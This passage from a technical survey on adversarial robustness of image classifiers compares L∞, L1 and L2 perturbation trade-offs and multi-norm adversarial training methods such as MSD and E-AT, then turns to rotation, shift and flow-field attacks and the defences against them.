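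Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, worked out what this means for training. They started from an equivalence that Xu and colleagues had proved for support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier. Under mild conditions, training on worst-case changes to the data is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. Resisting L∞ noise calls for a penalty on Σ|wᵢ|, which drives many weights to zero. Resisting L1 changes calls for a penalty on the largest weight, which spreads the decision evenly over many features. Demontis and colleagues measure this evenness as

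$$E = \frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{d\,\max_i |w_i|}$$

where d is the number of features. E is 1/d when only one weight is non-zero and 1 when all weights have the same size. For any input, the distance to the decision boundary is E × d times as long in L1 as in L∞. In Tramèr and Boneh's task, that ratio is 1 for the classifier that uses x₀ and 10,000 for the one that sums the weak features.

Demontis and colleagues tested the L1 side of this prediction on spam emails and malicious PDF files, where an attacker wants to change as few words or keywords as possible. As the attacker changed more features, detection fell most slowly for the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight. They ran L1 and L2 attacks but no L∞ attacks, so the experiments don't show whether this classifier is less robust to L∞ attacks.

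Tramèr and Boneh's argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, as long as one of them is below L2. Under L2, attacking either kind of feature takes a change of about the same size. With the numbers above, reversing all the weak features takes a change of L2 length 4, and flipping x₀ takes one of length 2.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Robustness to one perturbation type can also make a model ignore changes that should alter its label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish two ways for a classifier to fail. It is too sensitive if its label changes when a person's would not, as in every adversarial example discussed so far. It is too invariant if its label stays the same after a small change that would alter a person's label. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label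 never changes that label under attack, but it is maximally invariant.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended this argument to the choice of perturbation budget in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its true label. If the training budget is larger than ε*, a network that meets its training objective will give the changed image its old label, which is now wrong. If the budget is smaller than ε*, larger changes that leave the true label alone may still fool the network.

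A budget could avoid both problems only if every image with the same label as x were closer to x than any image with a different label. Lp norms don't have this property. Jacobsen and colleagues give an example using an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball. A nearly invisible change to the photograph has an L2 length of 24.3, while a change of length 23.2 removes the ball and leaves a strawberry. Both lengths are around ten times the usual L2 budgets for ImageNet, so the example shows a flaw in the norm more than a problem with current practice. A distance with this property would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because it would let you label any image correctly by taking one example of each class and choosing the nearest.

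Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, where networks can withstand large perturbations. For each digit, their attack searches rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes for a close match, then moves the digit towards that match as far as the perturbation budget allows. They asked 40 people to label the results. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, people agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 automatically altered digits and for 88% of the digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand.

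These images exposed a weakness in a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Its designers had proved that the network would give at least 87% of test digits their original label after any L∞ change of up to 0.4. Consistent with the proof, the network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits. But its labels matched those people gave for only 63% of these digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones. The proof was correct, but it covered altered images for which the original label was no longer right.

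Networks trained with larger L∞ budgets agreed less often with people on the digits whose labels had changed. The harm also extended to perturbations larger than those the training protected against. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks of size 0.3, but it was worse than an undefended network on label-changing attacks of that size.

However, the comparison with undefended networks uses few images. At a budget of 0.3, people clearly changed their label for only 21 of the 100 automatically altered digits. On label-changing images at that budget, an undefended network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained network's never did. In the 2019 study, the undefended network's labels never matched people's either.

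Overly invariant networks can still do well on ordinary test images because benchmark datasets are less varied than the images people can label. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and L∞ noise of 0.4 hardly changes that number. A network can rely on such a feature even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding random rotations and shifts to training reduced the problem, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

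This limits how well training with a larger budget can prepare a model for unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, even the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 may be too large for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack against their best network, which classified 74% of the attacked images correctly. From a small human study, they estimated that people would score only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

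### Evidence from real images

Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so the theorems do not necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suspect that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some of the simple distribution's properties.

Whether errors are unavoidable depends on how much an attacker can make the classes overlap. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves an exact version of this for two equally common classes. If an attacker can turn a pair of inputs, one from each class, into the same image, a classifier can get at most one of them right. If at most a share m of the data can be divided into such pairs, the best possible classifier has an error of m/2. In Theorem 1, the attacker can use either norm, which allows every input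 to be paired, so m = 1 and the error is at least 1/2.

For a single norm at the usual budgets, real image datasets show almost no such overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance between images with different labels. The smallest distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212. An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if they are within twice the budget of each other, which is 0.063 for the usual budget of 8/255. Yang and colleagues found similar results on MNIST and two other datasets after excluding a few duplicated or noisy images. They proved that when classes are this far apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The toy task is different because its noise is unbounded, so the classes overlap even before an attack, and because its L∞ budget equals the distance between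 the class means.

Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images in the datasets. The altered CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues showed to people were not in the dataset, and some lay within 8/255 of an image with a different true label. A classifier could therefore be perfectly robust according to the dataset's labels and still give answers that people would call wrong.

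Separation in L∞ also doesn't establish that classes stay separate when an attacker may use L1 as well. An L∞ distance of 0.212 between two images guarantees only that at least one pixel value differs by that much, and an L1 budget of 12 could erase 56 such differences. Photographs of different objects normally differ in thousands of pixel values, so extensive overlap between classes seems unlikely, but the L∞ measurements alone don't rule it out.

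Trained networks give more direct evidence. If L∞ and L1 attacks were as incompatible on CIFAR-10 as in the toy task, no network could average more than 10% accuracy across the two attacks, the same as always predicting one class. Croce and Hein's L1-trained ResNet-18 averaged 40.8%, so the strict conflict in Theorem 1 doesn't hold there. A milder conflict might, since using the better specialist for each attack would average 53.8%.

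Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) found a wider gap for provable robustness in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. Their CIFAR-10 network trained for L∞ was provably robust to L2 changes on only 6.0% of images, and the one trained for L2 was provably robust to L∞ changes on none. But a failed proof doesn't mean an attack would succeed. Training for both norms raised the share of images with provable robustness to each, so the low figures partly reflect what the networks had trained on.

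Some of the remaining trade-off may come from poor generalization to new images. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images and 43.5% on test images. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's output, dropout narrowed the gap between training and test robust accuracy from 43 points to 26 and raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. With standard adversarial training, dropout left robust test accuracy at about 43%. These tests used only L∞ attacks.

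Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against two attacks at once. The networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so the trade-off appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorized the training images because they couldn't find features robust to both attacks. Too little training data could produce the same pattern.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports lower robust error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with joint L1, L2 and L∞ attacks when the training set was larger or the signal was stronger relative to the noise. But more data usually helps against a single attack too. To distinguish a shortage of data from a real conflict between features, one would have to check whether the gap between jointly trained networks and those trained against a single attack closes as the training set grows.

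## Training against several perturbation types at once

If robustness to L∞ noise doesn't bring robustness to L1 changes, an obvious response is to train on both. The trainer then has to search the union of the allowed perturbation sets for the worst version of each image. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they search and how much computation they need.

### Max and avg training

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two simple rules. Both run a separate attack A₁, …, Aₙ for each of the n perturbation types on every training image. "Max" training then uses only the altered image with the highest loss, while "avg" training uses all of them:

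$$\text{max:}\ \max_k L(\theta, A_k(x), y) \qquad\qquad \text{avg:}\ \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(\theta, A_k(x), y)$$

If an image has a loss of 2.0 under the L∞ attack and 0.5 under the L1 attack, max training uses only the L∞ version, which targets the union error. Avg training gives both versions equal weight, which targets the average error. With both methods, the compute needed for the attacks grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

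Training against L1 also needs a fast L1 attack, but the steepest L1 step changes only one number at a time. Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed SLIDE (Sparse L1 Descent). At each step, it finds the gradient components with the largest absolute values, moves the corresponding input numbers by equal amounts in the directions that raise the loss, and projects the result back onto the L1 ball. If it keeps the top 1% of components, a step on a CIFAR-10 image changes about 31 of the 3,072 numbers. SLIDE also skips any number already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of the valid range. When Tramèr and Boneh kept the percentage fixed during training, the network overfitted to it, so they drew a new percentage between 0.5% and 20% for each attack.

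On CIFAR-10 they used budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and 2000/255, or about 7.8, for L1. Both are smaller than the usual ones.

| Training | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Avg | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Max | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If there were no trade-off, one network could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%, the lower of their two scores. Max training came within about five points of that maximum and beat the better specialist's union accuracy by eight points. The max-trained network's union accuracy is close to its L1 accuracy, so nearly every image it classified correctly under L1 attacks was classified correctly under L∞ attacks too. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the attack.

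### Threshold filters on MNIST

The same two rules did much worse on MNIST, where Tramèr and Boneh trained against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks with budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10. Models trained on a single norm scored 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% on their own norms, so the ceiling for union accuracy was 71.8%. Avg training reached 49.9% and max training 52.4%.

Part of the reason lies in the network's first layer. Most MNIST pixels are either black (0) or white (1). An L∞-trained network learns filters that compute

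$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x - 0.3))$$

for some positive α. Their output is zero until a pixel's value exceeds 0.3. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which isn't enough to activate the filter.

An L1 attacker with a budget of 10 could turn ten black pixels completely white and activate many filters. But a gradient-based attack has trouble finding which pixels to change. Raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.1 leaves the filter's output at zero, so the gradient through the filter is also zero and doesn't reveal that a larger change would affect the loss.

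Attacks that don't use gradients can find the step. The L∞-trained network kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE but only 15.0% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. Against L2 perturbations, its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which is also gradient-free.

Max and avg training don't discourage these filters, because the L1 and L2 attacks used in training are also gradient-based. The filters reduce the training loss for all three norms but actually protect only against L∞. Training on L2 alone avoided the problem, apparently by luck. The L2-trained network did slightly worse under L2 PGD than the L∞-trained one (74.7%), so threshold filters would have lowered its training loss too. But it learned a different solution, and it scored 71.8% under the combined L2 attacks, compared with 11.3% for the L∞-trained network.

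### Multi steepest descent

Max training runs three searches that never share what they find. Maini and colleagues combined them into one attack, multi steepest descent (MSD), which chooses a norm again at every step:

$$\delta_p = P_p\big(\delta + v_p(\delta)\big)\ \text{ for } p = 1, 2, \infty, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \text{the } \delta_p \text{ with the highest loss}$$

Here v_p is the steepest step for norm p, and P_p projects the result onto that norm's ball.

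Take an image with just three values, and suppose that changing them by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ raises the loss by 6δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 3δ₃. The gradient is then (6, 2, 3), which has length 7. Let the budgets be 0.2 for L∞, 0.28 for L2 and 0.4 for L1, with step sizes of 0.12, 0.21 and 0.3. If earlier steps have reached δ = (0.12, 0.04, 0.06), the loss has risen by 0.98 so far. The three candidates for the next step are:

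| Norm | After the step | After projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.24, 0.16, 0.18) | (0.20, 0.16, 0.18) | 2.06 |
| L2 | (0.30, 0.10, 0.15) | (0.24, 0.08, 0.12) | 1.96 |
| L1 | (0.42, 0.04, 0.06) | (0.38, 0, 0.02) | 2.34 |

The L∞ step adds 0.12 to every value, and the projection cuts the first value back to 0.20. The L2 step follows the gradient to a point of length 0.35, which the projection multiplies by 0.8. The L1 step adds 0.3 to the value with the largest gradient. This brings the sum to 0.52, so the projection subtracts 0.04 from each value to return the sum to 0.4.

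The L1 candidate has the highest loss, so all three norms start from (0.38, 0, 0.02) at the next step. The L1 candidate again has the highest loss at that step and reaches (0.40, 0, 0), where the loss has risen by 2.4, the maximum anywhere in the union. On real images, the L1 step changes between 5 and 20 values. Max training would find the same point because this loss is linear. On a curved loss, the two methods can find different points, since MSD can begin with L∞ steps and finish with L1 steps.

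The three candidates share one gradient calculation, so MSD takes about twice as much compute as ordinary adversarial training, while max and avg take about three times as much.

Maini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. On MNIST, with the budgets Tramèr and Boneh used, MSD reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg.

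These MNIST results for max and avg are well below Tramèr and Boneh's, at least partly because the evaluations differed. Maini and colleagues used more attacks and ran most of them from ten random starting points. When they tested the same MSD network with an evaluation closer to Tramèr and Boneh's, its union accuracy rose from 58.4% to 65.2%.

MSD was also easier to tune. In a search over training settings on MNIST, about 40% of MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of max runs exceeded even 40%. Changing the relative step sizes reduced the number of threshold filters in MSD networks but had almost no effect on max and avg networks. Maini and colleagues had to train max and avg networks with an L2 budget of 0.3, instead of the 0.5 used in testing, to get the best CIFAR-10 results for those methods.

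### Stronger L1 attacks

The L1 attacks behind these results turned out to be too weak. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, traced part of the problem to how earlier attacks kept pixel values between 0 and 1. Those attacks projected the perturbation onto the L1 ball and then clipped each pixel, which can leave much of the L1 budget unused.

For example, take two pixels with values of 0.9 and 0.5, an L1 budget of 0.4, and a step that would raise them by 0.5 and 0.2. Projecting onto the L1 ball reduces these increases to 0.35 and 0.05. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so after clipping the total change is 0.15. An exact projection onto the changes that satisfy both the L1 budget and the pixel maximum gives increases of 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 0.3, twice as much.

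Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, uses the exact projection. It also starts with steps that change many pixel values and narrows them to fewer as the search goes on. They built an L1 version of AutoAttack around it and tested published CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 12:

| Network | L1 accuracy, as first reported | L1 accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 53.0 | 46.5 |
| Avg, from Maini and colleagues | 54.0 | 46.8 |
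| Learned noise (described below) | 55.0 | 51.9 |

Union accuracy can't exceed accuracy on any one norm, so the 47.0% for MSD must fall to 46.5% or lower. It is probably below 46.5%, since L∞ and L1 attacks are unlikely to succeed on exactly the same images. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the MSD network that Croce and Hein tested had 82.1% clean accuracy, while Maini and colleagues reported 81.1%.

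Weak attacks also made training less effective. The network that Maini and colleagues trained on L1 alone classified 69.1% of images correctly under the L1 version of PGD but only 7.9% under all their L1 attacks together. Croce and Hein suspect that this version of PGD always changes about the same number of pixels, so training never covers the rest of the L1 ball. Training on L1-APGD instead gave 60.3% accuracy under Croce and Hein's L1 AutoAttack.

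### Random sampling and learned noise

Running just one attack on each batch of images takes less compute than running every attack. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) choose the attack at random, with equal probability for each perturbation type, and call this stochastic adversarial training (SAT). The compute per batch stays about the same however many types the trainer includes, because the network trains on them across many batches instead of all in the same batch.

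Their full method adds a second network, a generator that takes an image and some random numbers and produces noise for that image. Each training step has three updates:

1. Update a temporary copy of the classifier on images with the generator's noise.
2. Adjust the generator so that this temporary classifier has a lower loss on attacked images.
3. Discard the temporary classifier, generate new noise, and update the real classifier on the loss below.

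$$L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \beta\cdot \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{clean}},\, p_{\text{adv}},\, p_{\text{noise}}\big)$$

The three p's are the classifier's label probabilities for the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when all three agree and grows as they differ, and β sets its weight. The generator's noise has to be useful for training but doesn't have to resemble any attack.

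This network had the highest L1 accuracy of the three jointly trained networks in the table above. However, L1 is only one of its three norms, and the result gives little evidence of how much the generator adds to random sampling.

### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein reduced the number of attacks further. Their convex-hull argument implies that, at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, robustness to L1 and L∞ should bring robustness to L2 with it. Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) therefore runs either an L1 or an L∞ attack on each batch. It chooses norm p with probability

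$$\frac{\mathrm{err}_p}{\mathrm{err}_1 + \mathrm{err}_\infty}$$

where err_p is the network's recent error rate under that attack. The L∞-trained ResNet-18 they started from had test errors of 51.9% under L∞ and 92.3% under L1. With those error rates, E-AT would choose L1 for 64% of batches, and the share would fall as L1 robustness improved.

Two other observations suggest that L2 attacks add little. Croce and Hein found that the L2 attack almost never produced the highest loss during max training, and that MSD almost never took an L2 step. When Maini and colleagues removed L2 from MSD training on MNIST, accuracy under L2 PGD fell by only two points.

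Croce and Hein also compared all the methods under the same strong attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 both from scratch and by fine-tuning the L∞-trained network for three epochs (passes through the training data).

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Union, from scratch | Union, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 151 | 6.3 | 7.7 (before fine-tuning) |
| SAT | 161 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
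| Avg | 479 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| Max | 466 | 44.0 | 42.2 |
| MSD | 306 | 43.9 | 42.6 |
| E-AT | 160 | 42.4 | 42.2 |

MSD's twelve-point lead over max has disappeared. That lead now looks more like a result of max training being hard to tune than of MSD searching better, although MSD still takes a third less time. The best union accuracy is about four points below the 48.1% that a model trained only on L∞ achieves against L∞ attacks, a gap similar to the one Tramèr and Boneh found at smaller budgets. When trained from scratch, E-AT is another point or two less accurate, but it takes barely longer than training on one norm. After fine-tuning, max, MSD and E-AT are too close to rank. E-AT and SAT may have had a small advantage, since Croce and Hein trained them with APGD and the other three methods with older attacks.

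E-AT takes little compute, so it can be applied to much larger networks. Three epochs of E-AT fine-tuning raised the L1 accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16, one of the most robust L∞-trained networks of its time, from 8.1% to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S, a transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its L∞ accuracy from 41.7% to 36.4%. Starting from a network with ordinary training worked much worse, even with 15 epochs of E-AT.

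### RAMP and certified training

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) addresses the conflict between norms by combining two techniques. Logit pairing penalizes a network for giving different scores to different versions of the same image, and gradient projection adjusts conflicting gradients before merging them into one update. Like max and avg training, RAMP produces a single set of weights that has to work for every norm.

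All of these methods use attacks to estimate the worst case, so a network can still reach a low training loss if its weak points are hard for the attacks to find, as happened with the MNIST networks. Certified training avoids this by minimizing an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set. For a union of norms, the bound has to hold in every ball. It remains valid for networks with threshold filters, because it doesn't depend on finding the worst point.

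However, the certified bounds are loose. Croce and Hein's provable defence for all Lp norms works only for small networks and relatively small perturbation budgets. Tramèr and Boneh expected that certifying robustness to several perturbation types would widen the existing gap between provable robustness and what adversarial training achieves in practice. Jiang, Cheung and Singh had more encouraging results, with gains from certified training on L2 and L∞ together.

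### Attacks outside the union

Training on several Lp norms also helps against some attacks that none of those norms covers. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on eight such attacks on CIFAR-10. Three change only part of the image: a few pixels (L0), a patch, or a frame around the edge. The other five are adversarial versions of fog, snow, Gabor noise (a striped pattern), elastic warps and JPEG-space changes. The last two columns cover all eight attacks, and the other columns show six of them.

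| Training | L0 | Patch | Frame | Snow | Fog | JPEG | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 47.3 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 7.3 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 35.9 | 36.0 | 5.1 | 30.5 | 2.0 |
| L1 | 40.9 | 41.3 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 34.9 | 8.6 |
| Max | 35.1 | 34.6 | 32.7 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 39.7 | 15.3 |
| E-AT | 39.5 | 37.7 | 30.5 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 15.9 |

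For most attacks, E-AT does about as well as the better of the L∞ and L1 specialists. Its union accuracy is higher mainly because it does badly on fewer attacks. The L∞ specialist fails on L0 and JPEG attacks, and the L1 specialist does badly on snow. E-AT beats both specialists by a wide margin only on JPEG, which suggests that robustness to both norms together protects against some changes that robustness to either alone does not.

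Calling all eight attacks unseen overstates how different they are from the attacks used in training. An L0 attack makes large changes to a few pixels, which an L1 attacker can also do, and L1 training alone gives the best L0 accuracy in the table. Fog looks least like Lp noise, and every robust network in the table does worse on it than the network with ordinary training. E-AT's union accuracy of 15.9% is nearly twice that of any network in the comparison without multi-norm training (including one trained on LPIPS), but at least one of the eight attacks still succeeds on about five out of six images.

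### Noise and colour changes together

The union can also include quite different types of perturbation. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) study Lp noise combined with semantic attacks such as ACE, which shifts the colours of the whole image. They argue that a single set of weights must then meet conflicting requirements, one from each type of attack, on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

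A network resists small Lp noise better when this gradient is small in every direction. To resist colour shifts, it only needs the gradient to be close to zero along directions that change colour. But the network must also respond to whatever distinguishes the classes, so the gradient needs a component of at least some size C along a useful direction, given by the unit vector u. For L2 noise, the shortest such gradient has length C and points along u. If the network must also ignore a colour direction at an angle φ to u, the gradient can use only the part of u at right angles to that direction, and its minimum length rises to C/sin φ. At 30°, this is twice as long, so a small amount of noise can raise the loss twice as much. The argument holds only for small perturbations and assumes that the useful direction partly overlaps with colour.

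TaFD tries to avoid the conflict by using different parts of the network for different attacks. Xie and colleagues found that Lp noise consists mostly of fine detail (high spatial frequencies), while ACE makes smooth changes across the image (low frequencies). They group the known attacks by frequency pattern and train a small classifier to assign each incoming image to a group. Layers in the main network then filter the image's features by frequency and process them with weights reserved for that group.

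Their results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, show how differently the methods strike the balance:

| Method | L∞ noise | ACE colour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5 | 2.9 |
| Learned noise (Madaan and colleagues) | 4.7 | 30.3 |
| TaFD | 13.6 | 37.4 |

TaFD has the best average of the three, but its L∞ accuracy is only slightly more than half of RAMP's, which matched that of a network trained on L∞ alone. So separate weights have reduced the conflict but not removed it.

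Choosing a group is an all-or-nothing decision, which blocks ordinary gradients and could make attacks look weaker than they are. Xie and colleagues therefore used a substitute gradient for that step when they attacked the network. Unseen attacks pose a further difficulty because the groups come from known attacks, and a new attack must be assigned to one of them even if it fits none.

### One model for many budgets

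Networks also specialize in the perturbation budget they trained on. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. The network trained at 1/255 kept 86.8% accuracy at that budget but only 20.5% at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 kept 43.1% accuracy at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was 84.1%, eleven points below the ordinarily trained network's.

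Drawing the budget at random during training gives a compromise, with 87.6% clean accuracy and 39.2% at 8/255. Hou and Liu instead make the budget an input to the network. A small additional network turns ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of the main network's features F(x):

$$(1 + \Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two element by element. The same weights can then behave more like an ordinary network at ε = 0 and more like a robust one at 8/255, for 4.6% more parameters. During training, each attack uses a randomly drawn budget, and the network receives that budget as its ε.

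On CIFAR-10, this Threat Conditional Network matched or beat the specialist at every non-zero budget, with 45.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.9% clean accuracy. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 version scored 21.8% at 8/255, while the specialist scored 39.6%. The robust accuracies were measured with a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

The network also needs a value for ε at test time, and real attackers don't reveal their perturbation budget. Hou and Liu report that the network remains robust when the value is wrong, but a defender who can't estimate the budget still has to choose between clean accuracy and protection against larger attacks.

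## Robustness to rotations, shifts and warps

An Lp budget limits how much pixel values can change, but moving an object slightly can change many of those values by a lot. Attacks that move pixels therefore lie mostly outside the perturbation sets discussed so far, and training against Lp noise gives little protection from them.

### A one-pixel shift in numbers

Suppose a 32 × 32 colour image is black (0) on its left half and white (1) on its right. Shifting it one pixel to the right and filling the empty column with black turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 numbers change by 1, but the image looks the same.

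| | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a one-pixel shift | 1 | 9.8 | 96 |
| Usual CIFAR-10 budget | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Largest shift within the budget, in pixels | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

Shifting the image by a fraction s of a pixel changes the same 96 numbers by s, which gives the last row. An L∞ attacker can therefore move this edge by only 3% of a pixel. Photographs have fainter edges than this one, but many more of them.

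### Rotation and translation attacks

The attack of Engstrom and colleagues has three parameters, an angle θ and two shifts, a and b. It moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to the position (u′, v′), where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + a, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + b$$

With θ = 30° and a shift of (3, 0), a pixel at (10, 0) rotates to (8.7, 5.0) and then moves to (11.7, 5.0). Since the new coordinates are rarely whole numbers, the attack blends neighbouring pixels to get each colour. It fills the empty corners with black.

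Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways to search these parameters on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and 92.6% clean accuracy:

| Search | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| One random transformation | 60.9 |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.7 |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 20.1 |
| Grid of 775 combinations | 2.8 |

Gradient search over angles and shifts did slightly worse than a single random guess. The loss has many low peaks as these vary, and the search stops at whichever one it reaches. Under L∞ noise the peaks have similar heights, so where PGD stops matters much less.

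Cropping doesn't explain the low grid accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that no part of the image left the frame, a network trained on such images still scored only 6.6%.

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends the attack to six parameters, which also allows scaling, and sets it up for gradient search. A grid search with just five values per parameter would need 15,625 trials per image.

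### Flow-field attacks

StAdv gives every pixel its own displacement, which takes 2,048 parameters for a CIFAR-10 image. That is too many for a grid search, so Xiao and colleagues used gradients to find the displacements. If a pixel takes its colour from a point 0.3 pixels to its right, its new colour is 70% its old colour and 30% its right neighbour's. At a black-and-white edge, this changes the pixel's value by 0.3, almost ten times the usual L∞ budget.

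The attack looks for the flow field f that minimizes

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau \sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

The first term falls until the network scores a wrong class chosen by the attacker highest. The second, weighted by τ, adds up the differences in movement between each pixel p and its neighbours N(p). Shifting the whole image together adds no penalty, so the second term limits how much the image is distorted but not how far it moves. The displacements Xiao and colleagues found were largest near the edges of objects.

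People could hardly tell the warped images from the originals. Xiao and colleagues showed them pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, one original and one warped, for two seconds per pair and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped one 47% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

The StAdv attack succeeded about 99% of the time against two undefended CIFAR-10 networks. Against L∞-trained versions it succeeded 49.2% and 31.6% of the time, about twice as often as a strong pixel-based attack within the training budget. L∞ training gave some protection, but the amount depends on how the tester limits the warp. In a much harsher test by Laidlaw and colleagues, an L∞-trained network kept only 4.8% accuracy.

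### Spatial robustness after L∞ training

Engstrom and colleagues also ran the grid search on L∞-trained networks, with shifts and rotations both separately and together.

| Network | Clean | Shifts | Rotations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.7 | 34.1 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.2 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |

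On MNIST, L∞ training made the network much less accurate under shifts and left its accuracy under rotations about the same. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network scored lower under shifts or rotations alone, but training made little difference to the share of clean accuracy kept. Both networks kept a little over 70% under shifts and about 26% under rotations. When an attacker combined L∞ noise with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

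### Augmentation, worst-of-k training and voting

The simplest defence is data augmentation, which applies a random rotation and shift to each training image. Worst-of-k training is closer to adversarial training. Each time an image comes up, the trainer draws k random transformations, runs the network on each transformed image, and trains only on the one with the highest loss. With k = 10, this takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each. Engstrom and colleagues report about a sixfold increase in training time, and *Training or Architecture?* (2021) reports about a fivefold increase.

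Voting works at test time and needs no retraining. The defender classifies several copies of the image, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and returns the most common label. This helps because most transformations of an image don't cause an error, even when the worst one does.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | ImageNet clean | ImageNet grid |
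|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10 and voting | 93.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 56.5 |

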